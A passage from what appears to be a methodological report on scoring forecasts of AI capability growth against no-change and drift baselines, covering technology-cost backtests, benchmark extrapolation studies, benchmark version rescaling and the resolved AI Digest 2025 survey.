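Technology costs resemble AI progress more closely than sales do, because many of them change by a roughly constant percentage each year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + random step

Here μ is the drift, which is negative if the cost is falling, and the random steps have mean zero and standard deviation K. To produce the drift-in-logs baseline, the forecaster estimates μ from the average of the last m yearly changes and extends it h years ahead.

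The forecast can be wrong for two reasons. The random steps over h years add up to a variance of K²h. The estimated drift is also imprecise, with a variance of K²/m, and the forecaster multiplies it by h, which adds K²h²/m. Therefore

expected squared error = K² × (h + h²/m)

The table gives the square root of this, in units of K.

| Lead time in years | Drift known exactly | Drift estimated from 16 changes | Drift estimated from 5 changes |
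|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 2.56 | 3.16 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 4.03 | 5.48 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 6.71 | 10.00 |

When the lead time equals the number of past changes, half of the expected squared error comes from misjudging the drift. As the lead time increases further, the size of the error eventually grows almost in proportion to it.

The formula can be compared with the no-change forecast, whose expected squared error is K²h + μ²h². The first term is the same for both forecasts. Drift therefore has the smaller expected squared error if

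|μ| > K / √m

Whether drift is worth including in a forecast depends on its size relative to the random steps and on how many past changes the forecaster has seen. The lead time cancels out. Suppose the random steps of the dollar/yen rate were about 3.7% a month, the size of the no-change error. In November 1976 Meese and Rogoff had 44 past changes, so drift would have had to exceed 0.56% a month, or nearly 7% a year, to be worth including. For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond estimate a drift of −0.10 a year and a K of 0.15, so three yearly changes are enough to justify including drift. For transistors, with a drift of −0.50 and a K of 0.24, one is enough. The calculation assumes independent steps. If a surprise in one year tends to continue into the next, drift needs to be larger to beat no-change at lead times beyond the first few years.

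Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. They used only five past changes for each forecast and made 6,391 backtests, up to 20 years ahead. To pool the errors, they divided each one by K as estimated from the same five changes. Because that estimate is itself uncertain, the expected squared error becomes

(m − 1) / (m − 3) × (h + h²/m)

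The errors grew with lead time about as the formula predicts, but they were too large. With independent steps, the predicted squared errors were only about half the actual ones, and Farmer and Lafond rejected that version. They then let part of each year's surprise carry over into the next:

random step this year = new surprise + θ × last year's surprise

With θ = 0.63, the predictions matched the pooled errors well across all 20 lead times. Farmer and Lafond chose that value to fit the errors, so the close match is partly a result of that choice. Direct estimates from the individual series averaged about 0.25, which is inconsistent with the distribution of errors. They point out that such short series give poor estimates of θ, and that using one value for every technology is probably wrong.

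The choice of technologies also favours the model. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 that had not improved significantly, among them nuclear electricity and crude oil. They judged improvement from each complete series, including the years the backtests would forecast, so a forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to leave out. Even among the 53 that remained, progress at the longest lead times tended to be slower than forecast.

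Knowing more about a technology does not necessarily improve forecasts of it much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares this method with Wright's law, which relates cost to the total number of units produced so far. In the vast majority of cases, the two forecasts missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

The model can also estimate the chance that a price will be at or above the no-change forecast. From 33 yearly changes up to 2013, it predicts that the logarithm of the price of solar modules will fall by 1.7 by 2030, with a standard deviation of about 1.03. Farmer and Lafond conclude that the price in 2030 has roughly a 5% chance of being at or above its 2013 level.

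### From technology costs to AI

The formula for error growth applies to any series that behaves like a random walk with drift, so it can roughly estimate how quickly a trend forecast of AI progress becomes unreliable. But AI series are often shorter than those in Farmer and Lafond's data. A benchmark with four past scores has only three changes, and the pooled formula then divides by zero. Three changes can be almost equal by chance, which makes the estimated K nearly zero and the scaled error very large, much as a small denominator inflates the MASE.

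AI growth rates are also outside the tested range. The fastest-improving technology in the data was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by 0.84 a year in natural logs. A time horizon that doubles every seven months rises by 1.19 a year. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster also had larger random steps. If AI follows the same pattern, forecasts of it will have larger errors, but nobody can infer how much larger from slower technologies.

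Older data were useful for forecasting technology costs. The errors kept falling as Farmer and Lafond increased the number of past changes used to estimate the growth rate to 16, which suggests that growth rates were fairly stable. The acceleration that Ho and colleagues found in 2024 makes it less certain that growth rates in AI are stable, but using only recent data would leave even fewer changes from which to estimate them.

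Changes in what a series measures are a problem in both fields. Farmer and Lafond include television sets in their data, which improved greatly in quality while their price fell, and expect that consistent units would make the forecasts more accurate. In AI, a new benchmark version or a corrected time horizon can add a jump that doesn't reflect progress. An evaluator can avoid some of these jumps by recalculating the old values on the new scale before estimating drift and K.

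Pooling many AI benchmarks provides less evidence than pooling many technologies. A single strong model can raise scores on dozens of benchmarks at once, so a forecaster who did not expect it will miss them all in the same direction. Averaging the errors within each month before testing for significance, as Islam and Mohammed did with their customers, would prevent the test from treating these misses as independent.

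## Backtests of methods that extrapolate AI benchmarks

Searches of preprints and the wider web in October 2026 found no study that scores forecasts of AI capability by MASE, which *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* proposed in 2006. A few studies compare their forecasts with a no-change forecast. Others report only an error in percentage points, or how well a curve fits the data it was fitted to.

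Researchers who build general-purpose forecasting models score them more strictly. *This Time is Different* (2025), which evaluates large pretrained time-series models, calculates the MASE and divides it by the seasonal no-change forecast's score on the test data. The result is a relative MAE.

A plain MASE would be unreliable for most AI benchmarks because their histories are short. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compares a pretrained model from Google with classical methods on simulated series. In one scenario with a season of 12 periods, the denominator of the MASE varies by 9% between repeated simulations when there are 200 past values, and by 33% when there are 24. Many AI benchmarks have fewer than ten past values. This affects the ratio of two methods' errors much less, so the relative error is the more practical choice.

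### Predicting the size of the next record

In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) tried to beat a forecast of "no improvement". They collected 1,552 improvements in the best result on 435 machine-learning benchmarks, up to November 2021. Most benchmarks had only a few records, so they first developed their method on 1,731 records from 25 categories of speedruns (attempts to finish a video game as fast as possible).

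For the benchmarks, they convert each record error rate to log-odds and model how far it falls from one record to the next:

ln(fall in log-odds after record t) = α + β × ln(t) + random term

Each benchmark has its own α, but the model treats these values as draws from one normal distribution, so the estimate for a benchmark with three improvements also uses data from all the others. β is the same for every benchmark. The average α is estimated at −1.545 and β at −0.573, so a typical first improvement is 0.21 in log-odds and a typical fourth one is 0.10. An improvement of 0.21 would lower a 20% error rate to 16.8%, and one of 0.10 would lower it to 18.5%.

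To test the model, Erdil and Sevilla fitted it to all but the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks, then predicted the last one. For speedruns, they fitted it to the first ten records in each category and predicted the later ones. In a separate test, they used a related model to predict the speedrun record eight weeks ahead.

| Test | Measure | No-change error | Model's error | Model's error divided by no-change error |
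|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next benchmark record | RMSE | 24.04% | 16.93% | 0.70 |
| Next benchmark record | MAE | 16.9% | 10.61% | 0.63 |
| Next speedrun record | RMSE | 3.332% | 3.203% | 0.96 |
| Next speedrun record | MAE | 0.768% | 0.591% | 0.77 |
| Speedrun record in eight weeks | RMSE | 3.99% | 3.17% | 0.79 |

The gain on the benchmarks is large and very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.00001). For predictions of the next speedrun record, the MAE falls by almost a quarter but the RMSE barely changes, because most of the squared error comes from a few huge improvements that no method predicted.

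The benchmark test is easier than forecasting the state of a benchmark on a given date, because every target is a new record and the no-change forecast is therefore always wrong. Suppose the record error rate falls by 10 points in half of all quarters and doesn't change in the other half. A forecaster who predicts a fall of 7 points every quarter has a relative error of 0.3 in the quarters with a new record. Over all quarters, however, the forecaster misses by 3 points half the time and by 7 the other half. That averages 5 points, the same as the no-change forecast, which misses by 10 half the time and by 0 the other half. The eight-week test avoids this problem because it fixes the date in advance, and the method still beats the no-change forecast there, but Erdil and Sevilla ran that test only on speedruns.

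The benchmark test also differs from a strict backtest because the model was fitted to all the data except the last improvement on each benchmark. Its prediction of a final record from 2018 could therefore depend on results from other benchmarks in 2021. This matters less than it would for a model that forecasts dates, since the later data affect the prediction only through α and β.

No-change was also the only simple rule Erdil and Sevilla tried on the benchmarks, because the series were too short for a good moving average. On speedruns, they did try a moving average, which predicts that the next improvement will resemble recent ones. The model's RMSE was lower even though they had chosen the moving average's weights with hindsight, but the difference was too small to rule out luck (p = 0.15). The benchmark result therefore shows that the model predicts changes of roughly the right size,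 but not whether it would beat a drift baseline.

A forecast that is accurate on average can still be far off for any one record. The random term has a standard deviation of about 1 in natural logs, so the top of the model's 95% range for the size of an improvement is about 54 times the bottom.

### Six forecasting methods and no baseline

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, ran something closer to a true backtest, using 38 language models with scores on six benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following. Their six methods start from either a model's release date or the amount of computation used to train it. Two methods turn that input directly into a benchmark score with an S-curve. The other four first predict a measure of general ability with a straight line, then turn that measure into a score.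 The measure is either the model's Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers, or PC-1, a weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible.

The backtest split the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. Each method was fitted to the first group to predict the second, to the first two to predict the third, and to the first three to predict the fourth. The errors below are RMSEs in percentage points, calculated only on frontier models.

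| Starting point | Directly to the score | Through the Elo rating | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

The best method had an error of 8.2 points. In a separate test on all the models, Pimpale and colleagues used each new model's actual PC-1 instead of predicting it, and the error was still 6.8 points. Knowing a model's general ability therefore leaves much uncertainty about its score on any single benchmark.

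Neither set of results includes the error of a no-change forecast, so we can't tell whether the best method, with an error of 8.2 points, beat that baseline. If the best scores typically rose by 20 points between the training data and the test, the method's error was 0.41 times the no-change error. If they rose by 3 points, it was 2.7 times as large. A rise that small is plausible because some of the test windows covered only two months. We can still use the table to rank the six methods, but with so few frontier models, a gap such as 8.2 against 9.5 may be noise.

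Anyone could add a no-change baseline by using the best score in the training groups as the forecast for the next group. But the current test would be unfair to that baseline, because Pimpale and colleagues score forecasts only on frontier models and skip any group that contains none. This leaves out periods without progress, when a no-change forecast does best. A fairer test would compare forecasts with the best result to date at the end of each window, whether or not it had risen.

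*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) predicts the scores of 34 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from their scores on a programming benchmark. The RMSE is also 8.2 points. The reported correlation of 0.72 implies that a baseline of guessing the average GPQA score for every model would have an error of 8.2 / √(1 − 0.72²), or 11.8 points, so the ratio of the paper's error to the baseline's is 0.69. But this is a fit to models already in the data, and it predicts one current score from another, not a future score from a past one.

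### Scoring the forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues also made dated forecasts for three benchmarks of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. SWE-bench Verified contains real programming problems, Cybench contains cybersecurity exercises, and RE-Bench contains machine-learning research tasks. They started from release dates because most developers no longer publish training computation. They used Elo ratings, the second-best method in the backtest, because PC-1 needs many benchmark scores for each model.

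For agents with a simple scaffold (the program that gives a model its tools and instructions), the January 2026 forecasts were 54% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% on Cybench. For the best agents anyone had built, they were 87% and 66%. The forecast for RE-Bench, where human experts score 1, was 0.73.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, among the highest scores any developer had published by January. The high forecast of 87% was 6.1 points above that. If the no-change forecast starts from the 62.2% that Pimpale and colleagues cite for a public agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it is 18.7 points too low, and the high forecast's relative error is 0.33.

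That is a good result for a lead time of almost a year, but it covers only one target, and the relative error depends heavily on which figures are used. If the best score in February 2025 was 70%, the relative error rises to 0.56. Pimpale and colleagues also give the high forecast as 85% in their list of contributions, which would lower the relative error to 0.22 with the original starting point. They had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because the method ignores gains from letting models reason for longer, but this one was too high. One possible reason is that they set the top of the S-curve at 100%, which is too high if some of the problems are faulty.

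The low forecast has to be compared with a different result, because it describes an agent limited to 50 messages and three simple tools. Scoring it properly would require running the models of January 2026 under those limits. The forecast of 54% is 27 points below Anthropic's 80.9%, but much of that gap could come from the difference in scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one, a difference of 29 points.

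Their forecasts of dates are harder to fault. They expected the best agents to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The interval for matching human experts on RE-Bench runs from August 2025 to May 2033, which covers almost any plausible date.

### Fitting past data is not forecasting it

A curve's in-sample error is its error on the data used to fit it. A backtest measures out-of-sample error, which is the curve's error on data left out of the fit. A more flexible curve nearly always has a lower in-sample error, but its out-of-sample error can be higher because it may fit chance patterns that will not repeat.

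In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted several curves to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models released between 2019 and November 2025. An S-curve had a mean squared error of 27.37, against 339.93 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. The S-curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, was June 6, 2025. METR had argued that there was no sign of a slowdown, but Ge and colleagues concluded that a plateau was at least as consistent with the data.

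The comparison of errors favours the S-curve for reasons unrelated to forecasting. The S-curve has three adjustable numbers, one more than the exponential. Ge and colleagues also fitted it by minimising squared errors in minutes, the unit used in the comparison, while METR fitted its exponential by minimising squared errors in logs. Another model from Ge and colleagues multiplies an exponential for basic ability by a second term for reasoning ability. It can reproduce METR's curve almost exactly if the reasoning term is set near zero, yet its error is 2,874.67, more than eight times METR's. The extra flexibility can't explain this, so the difference must come from fitting the model to AI systems' successes and failures on individual tasks.

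The S-curve had the smallest in-sample error, but it has done badly on the first new data, which provide a rough out-of-sample test. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR originally put the time horizon of GPT-5, released two months after the estimated inflection, at 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the curve's ceiling is below about four and a half hours. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 starts at 5 hours, so all of it is above that ceiling. METR changed its set of tasks between the two measurements, which may explain part of the gap.

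Ge and colleagues say that all their errors are in-sample and that they did not aim to produce a rigorous forecast. They consider continued exponential growth plausible. Their preferred model, which multiplies two S-curves, gives about the same values as METR's exponential until July 2026 and levels off afterward, so only data from after that date can distinguish between them.

A proper backtest of time horizons would fit each curve to models released before some date and use it to predict the time horizons of later models. METR initially had little data for such a test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that an early analysis of models from 2023 onward gave a doubling time of about six months, while using only the models from 2024 gave about three. These rates imply fourfold and sixteenfold growth in a year. METR judged that no extrapolation from these data would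 be robust, and it added easier tasks so that it could measure models going back to GPT-2.

### Fixed models on newer questions

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) contains the most thorough comparison with a no-change forecast, but it studies how a fixed model's scores vary with the date of the questions. It uses 19 openly available models and 12 collections of dated questions, on subjects such as patents, court decisions and medical papers. Each series consists of one model's scores on the questions from successive years or months, so the scores change only because the questions do. For example, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did better on questions about more recent news and worse on citations in more recent scientific papers.

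Most benchmarks pool questions from all dates into one score. Thomas and colleagues treated that practice as a forecast that the next score will equal the average of the past ones. They compared it with the no-change forecast and several statistical methods. They repeated the monthly test on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with release dates, for 28 models. The table gives each method's relative MAE.

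| Method | Yearly scores | Monthly scores | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 1.54 | 1.25 | 1.82 |
| Straight line through past scores | 1.38 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Damped trend | 1.18 | 0.80 | 1.02 |
| ARIMA, a family of models that use past values and errors | 1.13 | 0.82 | 1.21 |
| Exponential smoothing, an average weighted toward recent scores | 1.04 | 0.79 | 1.07 |
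| Chronos-2, a large pretrained forecasting model | 0.97 | 0.77 | 1.04 |
| MAE of the no-change forecast, in percentage points | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |

Thomas and colleagues report each method's error relative to that of predicting the average of past scores. Against that baseline, a no-change forecast, which repeats the most recent score, reduces the error by 35% for yearly scores, 20% for monthly scores and 45% on LiveCodeBench. Chronos-2 reduces it by 37% for yearly scores, but this is only a 3% improvement over no-change, and on LiveCodeBench its error is larger than that of no-change.

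On monthly scores, by contrast, every statistical method beats the no-change forecast by 12% to 23%. Monthly scores are based on fewer questions than yearly ones, so the last value, which the no-change forecast repeats, is noisier. Methods that average several months remove some of that noise.

Noise may also explain the large errors on LiveCodeBench, which has 1,055 problems from 24 months, or about 44 a month. If a model solves half of all problems, its monthly score would have a standard error of up to 7.5 points because of chance differences in the problems. Two such scores would differ by about 8.5 points on average even if the model's ability and the problems' overall difficulty stayed the same, and the no-change error is about that size. This is a rough upper estimate, since the noise is smaller for models that solve far more or far fewer than half, but it suggests that no method could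 have done much better than no-change on these data. With related models grouped together, the error grew with the age of the score used, from 8.2 points at one month to 18.7 points at one year.

A forecast with a lower average error is not always better for picking the best model. On monthly scores, the no-change forecast had a smaller error than the average of past scores but was worse at picking the best model. All the models do worse in a month with hard questions, and a forecast that captures this has a smaller error without ranking the models any better. After Thomas and colleagues removed the errors that all 19 models shared, the no-change forecast's advantage over the average of past scores shrank from 20% to 3%.

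These results don't show that a no-change forecast predicts AI progress well, because the tests leave out the release of better models. A fixed model's scores can move in either direction, unlike a series of records.

### When the benchmark itself changes

Every error ratio in this field requires the last value, the forecast and the outcome to be on the same scale. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions up to August 2026 to check how often public data allow such comparisons. Only seven systems had both a published estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon, so methods that start from compute, including three that Pimpale and colleagues tested, could hardly be tried on time horizons. METR supplied 52 of the 71 measurements, so a fault in its tasks could affect most of them at once.

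METR replaced version 1.0 of its time-horizon measurements with version 1.1 in January 2026. Costa compared seven systems that had results from both versions by fitting

log2(new value) = α + β × log2(old value)

If β were 1, the new version would multiply every time horizon by the same factor. Costa estimates β at 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). At that value, a doubling on the old version corresponds to a 2.3-fold rise on the new one, so a doubling time of seven months becomes 5.8 months even though the AI systems are the same.

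An invented example shows how this affects an error ratio. Suppose both versions give the same score at 60 minutes, and the record on the old version is 120 minutes. Ann forecasts 480 minutes for next year and Ben forecasts 720. The outcome on the old version would have been 480 minutes, as Ann predicted. But METR now publishes only the new version, where the same system scores 60 × (480/60)^1.206, or 737 minutes.

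| | All values on the old version | Only the outcome on the new version | All values converted to the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-change error, in doublings | 2.00 | 2.62 | 2.41 |
| Ann's relative error | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Ben's relative error | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.29 |

In the middle column, the revision changed both the forecasters' errors and the no-change error they are divided by, so Ben scores better despite making the worse forecast. Converting all the values restores the correct ratios, because α cancels in each subtraction and β cancels in the division.

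Baselines that extrapolate growth can also be wrong when the growth rate comes from the old version and the new values come from the new one, even if progress continues at exactly its old rate. For each doubling that the drift-in-logs baseline predicts, the new version shows 1.206 doublings. The baseline then has a relative error of 0.206/1.206, or 0.17, even if the scorer converts the last value correctly. A forecaster with no insight into AI could beat this baseline by guessing high.

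Costa's slope is uncertain. Leaving out one system at a time gives slopes from 1.126 to 1.275, and the interval only just excludes 1. Costa used seven systems and estimates that about 31 would be needed to detect a 10% departure from 1 reliably. The method also treats the old values as exact, which tends to make the estimated slope too small.

The answer can also depend on the scale. Costa repeated the exercise with six systems that had scores on both MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope is 0.98 in log-odds, 1.31 in percentage points and 1.98 in logs of the score. MMLU-Pro therefore looks like MMLU with a constant shift in difficulty only on the log-odds scale. MMLU-Pro has different questions and more answer options, so even a slope near 1 would not prove that the two tests measure the same ability.

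Costa recommends that benchmark developers run both versions on a set of systems chosen in advance to cover the whole range of scores. Until they do, conversions will be rough. Using the slopes at the two ends of Costa's interval, the 480 minutes in the example convert to between 501 and 1,080 minutes, a range of more than one doubling. Running last year's leading model on the new tasks would put the no-change forecast on the new scale without a conversion, but Ann's and Ben's forecasts would still need one.

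## Human forecasts of AI progress that have resolved

People can use information that isn't in a fitted curve, such as which benchmarks AI companies are trying hardest to improve. For a survey about 2025, the organisers published the starting values along with the forecasts and the outcomes, so anyone can check whether this information helped by comparing the forecasts with a no-change forecast.

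### The 2025 survey

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to predict where AI would stand on December 31, 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people answered between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, 11 to 13 months ahead. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results, most respondents came through AI Digest's posts on X and its newsletter. Nearly three-quarters claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so the respondents were not typical of the public or of AI experts in general.

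Seven questions asked for a number, and four more asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings. Five of the seven concerned benchmarks: RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) and FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics problems). The sixth asked for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The seventh, on public concern, asked what share of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem in Gallup's monthly poll.

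Each respondent gave a median, and the survey's forecast is the median of those medians (Lifland, *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*). The error scores in the next two tables are this report's own calculations from the published figures, not the organisers' or Epoch AI's.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecasters' percentage error | No-change percentage error | Relative error |
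|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 3% | 46% | 0.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 9% | 11% | 0.77 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 24% | 57% | 0.43 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 17% | 66% | 0.26 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 2% | 41% | 0.04 |
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 47% | 85% | 0.56 |
| Public concern | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 220% | 28% | 7.86 |

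The forecasters beat no-change on every question except public concern. Whether they did better overall depends on how one averages the seven results.

| Summary | All seven questions | Without public concern |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE of the forecasters | 46% | 17% |
| MAPE of the no-change forecast | 48% | 51% |
| Mean relative error | 1.43 | 0.35 |
| Median relative error | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Geometric mean relative error | 0.37 | 0.22 |

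### Why the averages disagree

The forecasters were hardly better than a no-change forecast by MAPE, and 43% worse by the mean relative error. But their errors were well under half of the no-change errors by the median and the geometric mean.

The question about public concern causes most of the disagreement. The forecasters missed by only 1.4 percentage points, compared with 7.1 on SWE-bench Verified, but the actual value was so small that this counts as a 220% error, two-thirds of their total percentage error. The same question accounts for almost four-fifths of their total relative error because the poll figure moved by only 0.175 points, so the no-change forecast was almost right.

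Leaving the question out after seeing the result would make the forecasters look more accurate than they were. They were too high by a factor of 3.2, while the no-change forecast was too low by a factor of 1.4. The no-change forecast was more accurate on that question by any reasonable scale, and the summaries differ only in how much one large error can affect the overall score.

The median relative error is the best guide to how the forecasters did on a typical question, where their error was 43% as large as that of a no-change forecast. The median would be the same if they had predicted 20% for public concern. The geometric mean estimates the factor by which they typically reduced the error, but two nearly perfect forecasts lower it. If the FrontierMath result had been 44% instead of 40.7%, the geometric mean would have risen from 0.37 to 0.46, and the median would not have changed.

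The MAPE measures how far off the forecasts were on average, as a percentage. The mean relative error would suit someone whose losses grew with the ratio on each question, even if the quantity had barely moved, but it's hard to think of anyone in that position.

Four of the benchmarks are measured in percentage points, so their errors can be added together. The forecasters missed by a total of 40.4 points, and a no-change forecast missed by 121. Dividing the first total by the second gives a relative MAE of 0.33. Including public concern, which is also measured in percentage points, raises it only to 0.34.

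The choice of scale matters most for SWE-bench Verified. In percentage points, the forecast of 88% was closer to the outcome of 80.9% than the starting score of 71.7% was. In log-odds, the no-change baseline was slightly more accurate, missing by 0.51 against the forecast's 0.55. The step from 80.9% to 88% is smaller in points than the step from 71.7% to 80.9%, but it removes more than a third of the remaining failures.

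### Other starting values and outcomes

During the survey, OpenAI announced o3, which had much higher scores on two of the benchmarks. By Lifland's count, 138 forecasters answered before the announcement and 275 after it. The table above uses the later starting values. With the values from before o3 (0.60 for RE-Bench, 55% for SWE-bench Verified and 2% for FrontierMath), the no-change MAPE rises from 48% to 59%, the median relative error falls to 0.27 and the geometric mean falls to 0.28. Neither set of starting values fully fits the median forecast, because it includes both groups.

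This mixing also made the FrontierMath forecast look better than either group's. The combined median landed within a point of the outcome because the two groups missed in opposite directions. Epoch AI puts the median from before the announcement about 30 points below the outcome and the later median about 10 points above it. Measured from their own starting values, the groups had relative errors of roughly 0.8 and 0.6.

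Several other figures are open to dispute. The table changes one number at a time.

| Question | Changed figure | Relative error before | Relative error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Start of 55%, the best score before o3 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Start of 62%, the best eligible score in December 2024 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Cybench | Start of 45%, a score for OpenAI's o1 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
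| FrontierMath | Start of 18.7%, o3's score in Epoch AI's own test | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| OSWorld | Outcome of 66.3%, the figure first published | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Revenue | Start of $6.4 billion, a later estimate | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Public concern | Outcome of 1%, the figure for December 2025 | 7.86 | 1.82 |

The starting value for SWE-bench Verified is the most doubtful. Binksmith and colleagues did not accept o3's 71.7% because the model had five attempts at each problem, and the survey counted only single attempts. The outcome of 80.9% follows the single-attempt rule, so scoring a no-change forecast of 71.7% against it compares two different measurements. Some respondents also reasoned from 55%, probably because the organisers updated the reference figures several weeks after the survey opened. The 0.77 therefore probably understates the forecasters' margin over the no-change forecast.

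The organisers told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had measured o1 at 45%. Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third in the survey, notes that the outcome is also based on 39 tasks, of which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 (82%), because Anthropic had left out one of the original 40. Including that task would change the score only to 80% or 82.5%.

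The OSWorld scores are harder to correct because the starting score and the outcome don't measure quite the same thing. OSWorld's developers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks rely on live web pages. The RE-Bench outcome covers five of the seven tasks and comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had tested them.

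Cotra gives 1% as the share of Americans naming technology in December 2025, while Epoch AI's 0.625% is an average over a longer period. Scoring the same forecasts against 1% would reduce their MAPE from 46% to 29%.

### Growth baselines for revenue and OSWorld

The forecasters underestimated revenue the most. They expected $16 billion, and the companies reached $30.4 billion. The $4.7 billion figure that the organisers supplied was out of date because OpenAI's part of it came from August 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that the total was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024.

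Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year. A fair baseline can use only what was known at the time, and the forecasters had a revenue figure of $4.7 billion. Tripling it gives $14.1 billion, which is further off than the median forecast. Tripling $6.4 billion, a figure they did not have, gives $19.2 billion and misses by $11.2 billion, compared with $14.4 billion for the median forecast.

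The survey page contained enough data for a stronger baseline, a random walk with drift in logs, which assumes that each company's revenue keeps growing at its recent percentage rate. OpenAI's annualised revenue had grown from $1.6 billion to $3.6 billion in the eight months to August 2024. Growth at that rate for another 16 months, to the end of 2025, gives $18.2 billion. Anthropic's had grown from $100 million in September 2023 to a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024, and another year at that rate gives $6.3 billion. With xAI left at $100 million, the total is $24.6 billion. This baseline misses the actual total by $5.8 billion, less than half of the forecasters' error.

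This baseline depends heavily on the period chosen. OpenAI's growth from June to August 2024 alone, from $3.4 billion to $3.6 billion, would have given a total of only $12.1 billion. But respondents could see the growth over eight or ten months on the page, and the median respondent expected a good deal less.

Epoch AI considered whether respondents had confused annualised revenue with total revenue for the year, which would be lower. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and two to the full year. Cotra misread the question, but concluded that this had not affected her answer of about $17 billion because she had simply multiplied the supplied starting figure. Respondents who used this method would have reached the same forecast under either reading.

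A similar test is possible for OSWorld because the survey page gave both the best score in April 2024 (12.24%) and the latest one (24.5%). If we treat these scores as eight months apart, we can project each baseline forward by a year.

| Forecast for OSWorld | Value | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| No-change | 24.5% | 1.00 |
| Drift | 42.9% | 0.62 |
| S-curve | 53.5% | 0.40 |
| Median of the survey | 60% | 0.26 |
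| Drift in logs | 69.4% | 0.07 |

The forecasters were more accurate than the S-curve baseline but less accurate than the baseline that assumes drift in the logarithm of the score, although the latter would have predicted an impossible 196% a year later. We can't tell which baseline was right from two past scores on a benchmark whose tasks then changed, but the forecasters clearly expected a larger gain than the previous one.

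### What seven questions can show

If the forecasters had an even chance of beating a no-change forecast on each question, and the questions were independent, they would win at least six of seven in 6% of such surveys. But the questions are not independent. Claude Opus 4.5 set the final score on both SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and Epoch AI notes that results on all five benchmarks tend to rise together. If the benchmarks count as a single result, the forecasters won two of three, and they would do at least that well by chance half the time.

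Having 421 respondents does not help much with this problem. A larger group makes the median forecast more stable, but it adds no outcomes.

The same caution applies to the intervals that about a third of respondents gave, which they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. The outcome fell inside 87% of the intervals for both RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. The average over the seven questions is 77%, which looks well calibrated. But each question's percentage depends on one outcome, and if revenue had ended at $18 billion, many more of the 111 revenue intervals would have contained it.

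The survey provides little evidence that people's general views about AI affect how well they forecast one year ahead. Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 scored slightly higher on the benchmark questions than those who expected them sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

The written explanations suggest why some forecasts went wrong. On Cybench, several respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because they might imply dangerous hacking ability. On SWE-bench Verified, they expected companies to work hard on the benchmark because it features in many announcements. Epoch AI finds those arguments sound but is unsure why the score did not end closer to 90%. A few RE-Bench forecasts exceeded 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on the seven tasks, so those respondents had probably not checked the maximum.

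### A tournament that did include baselines

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Some were experts in these fields and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

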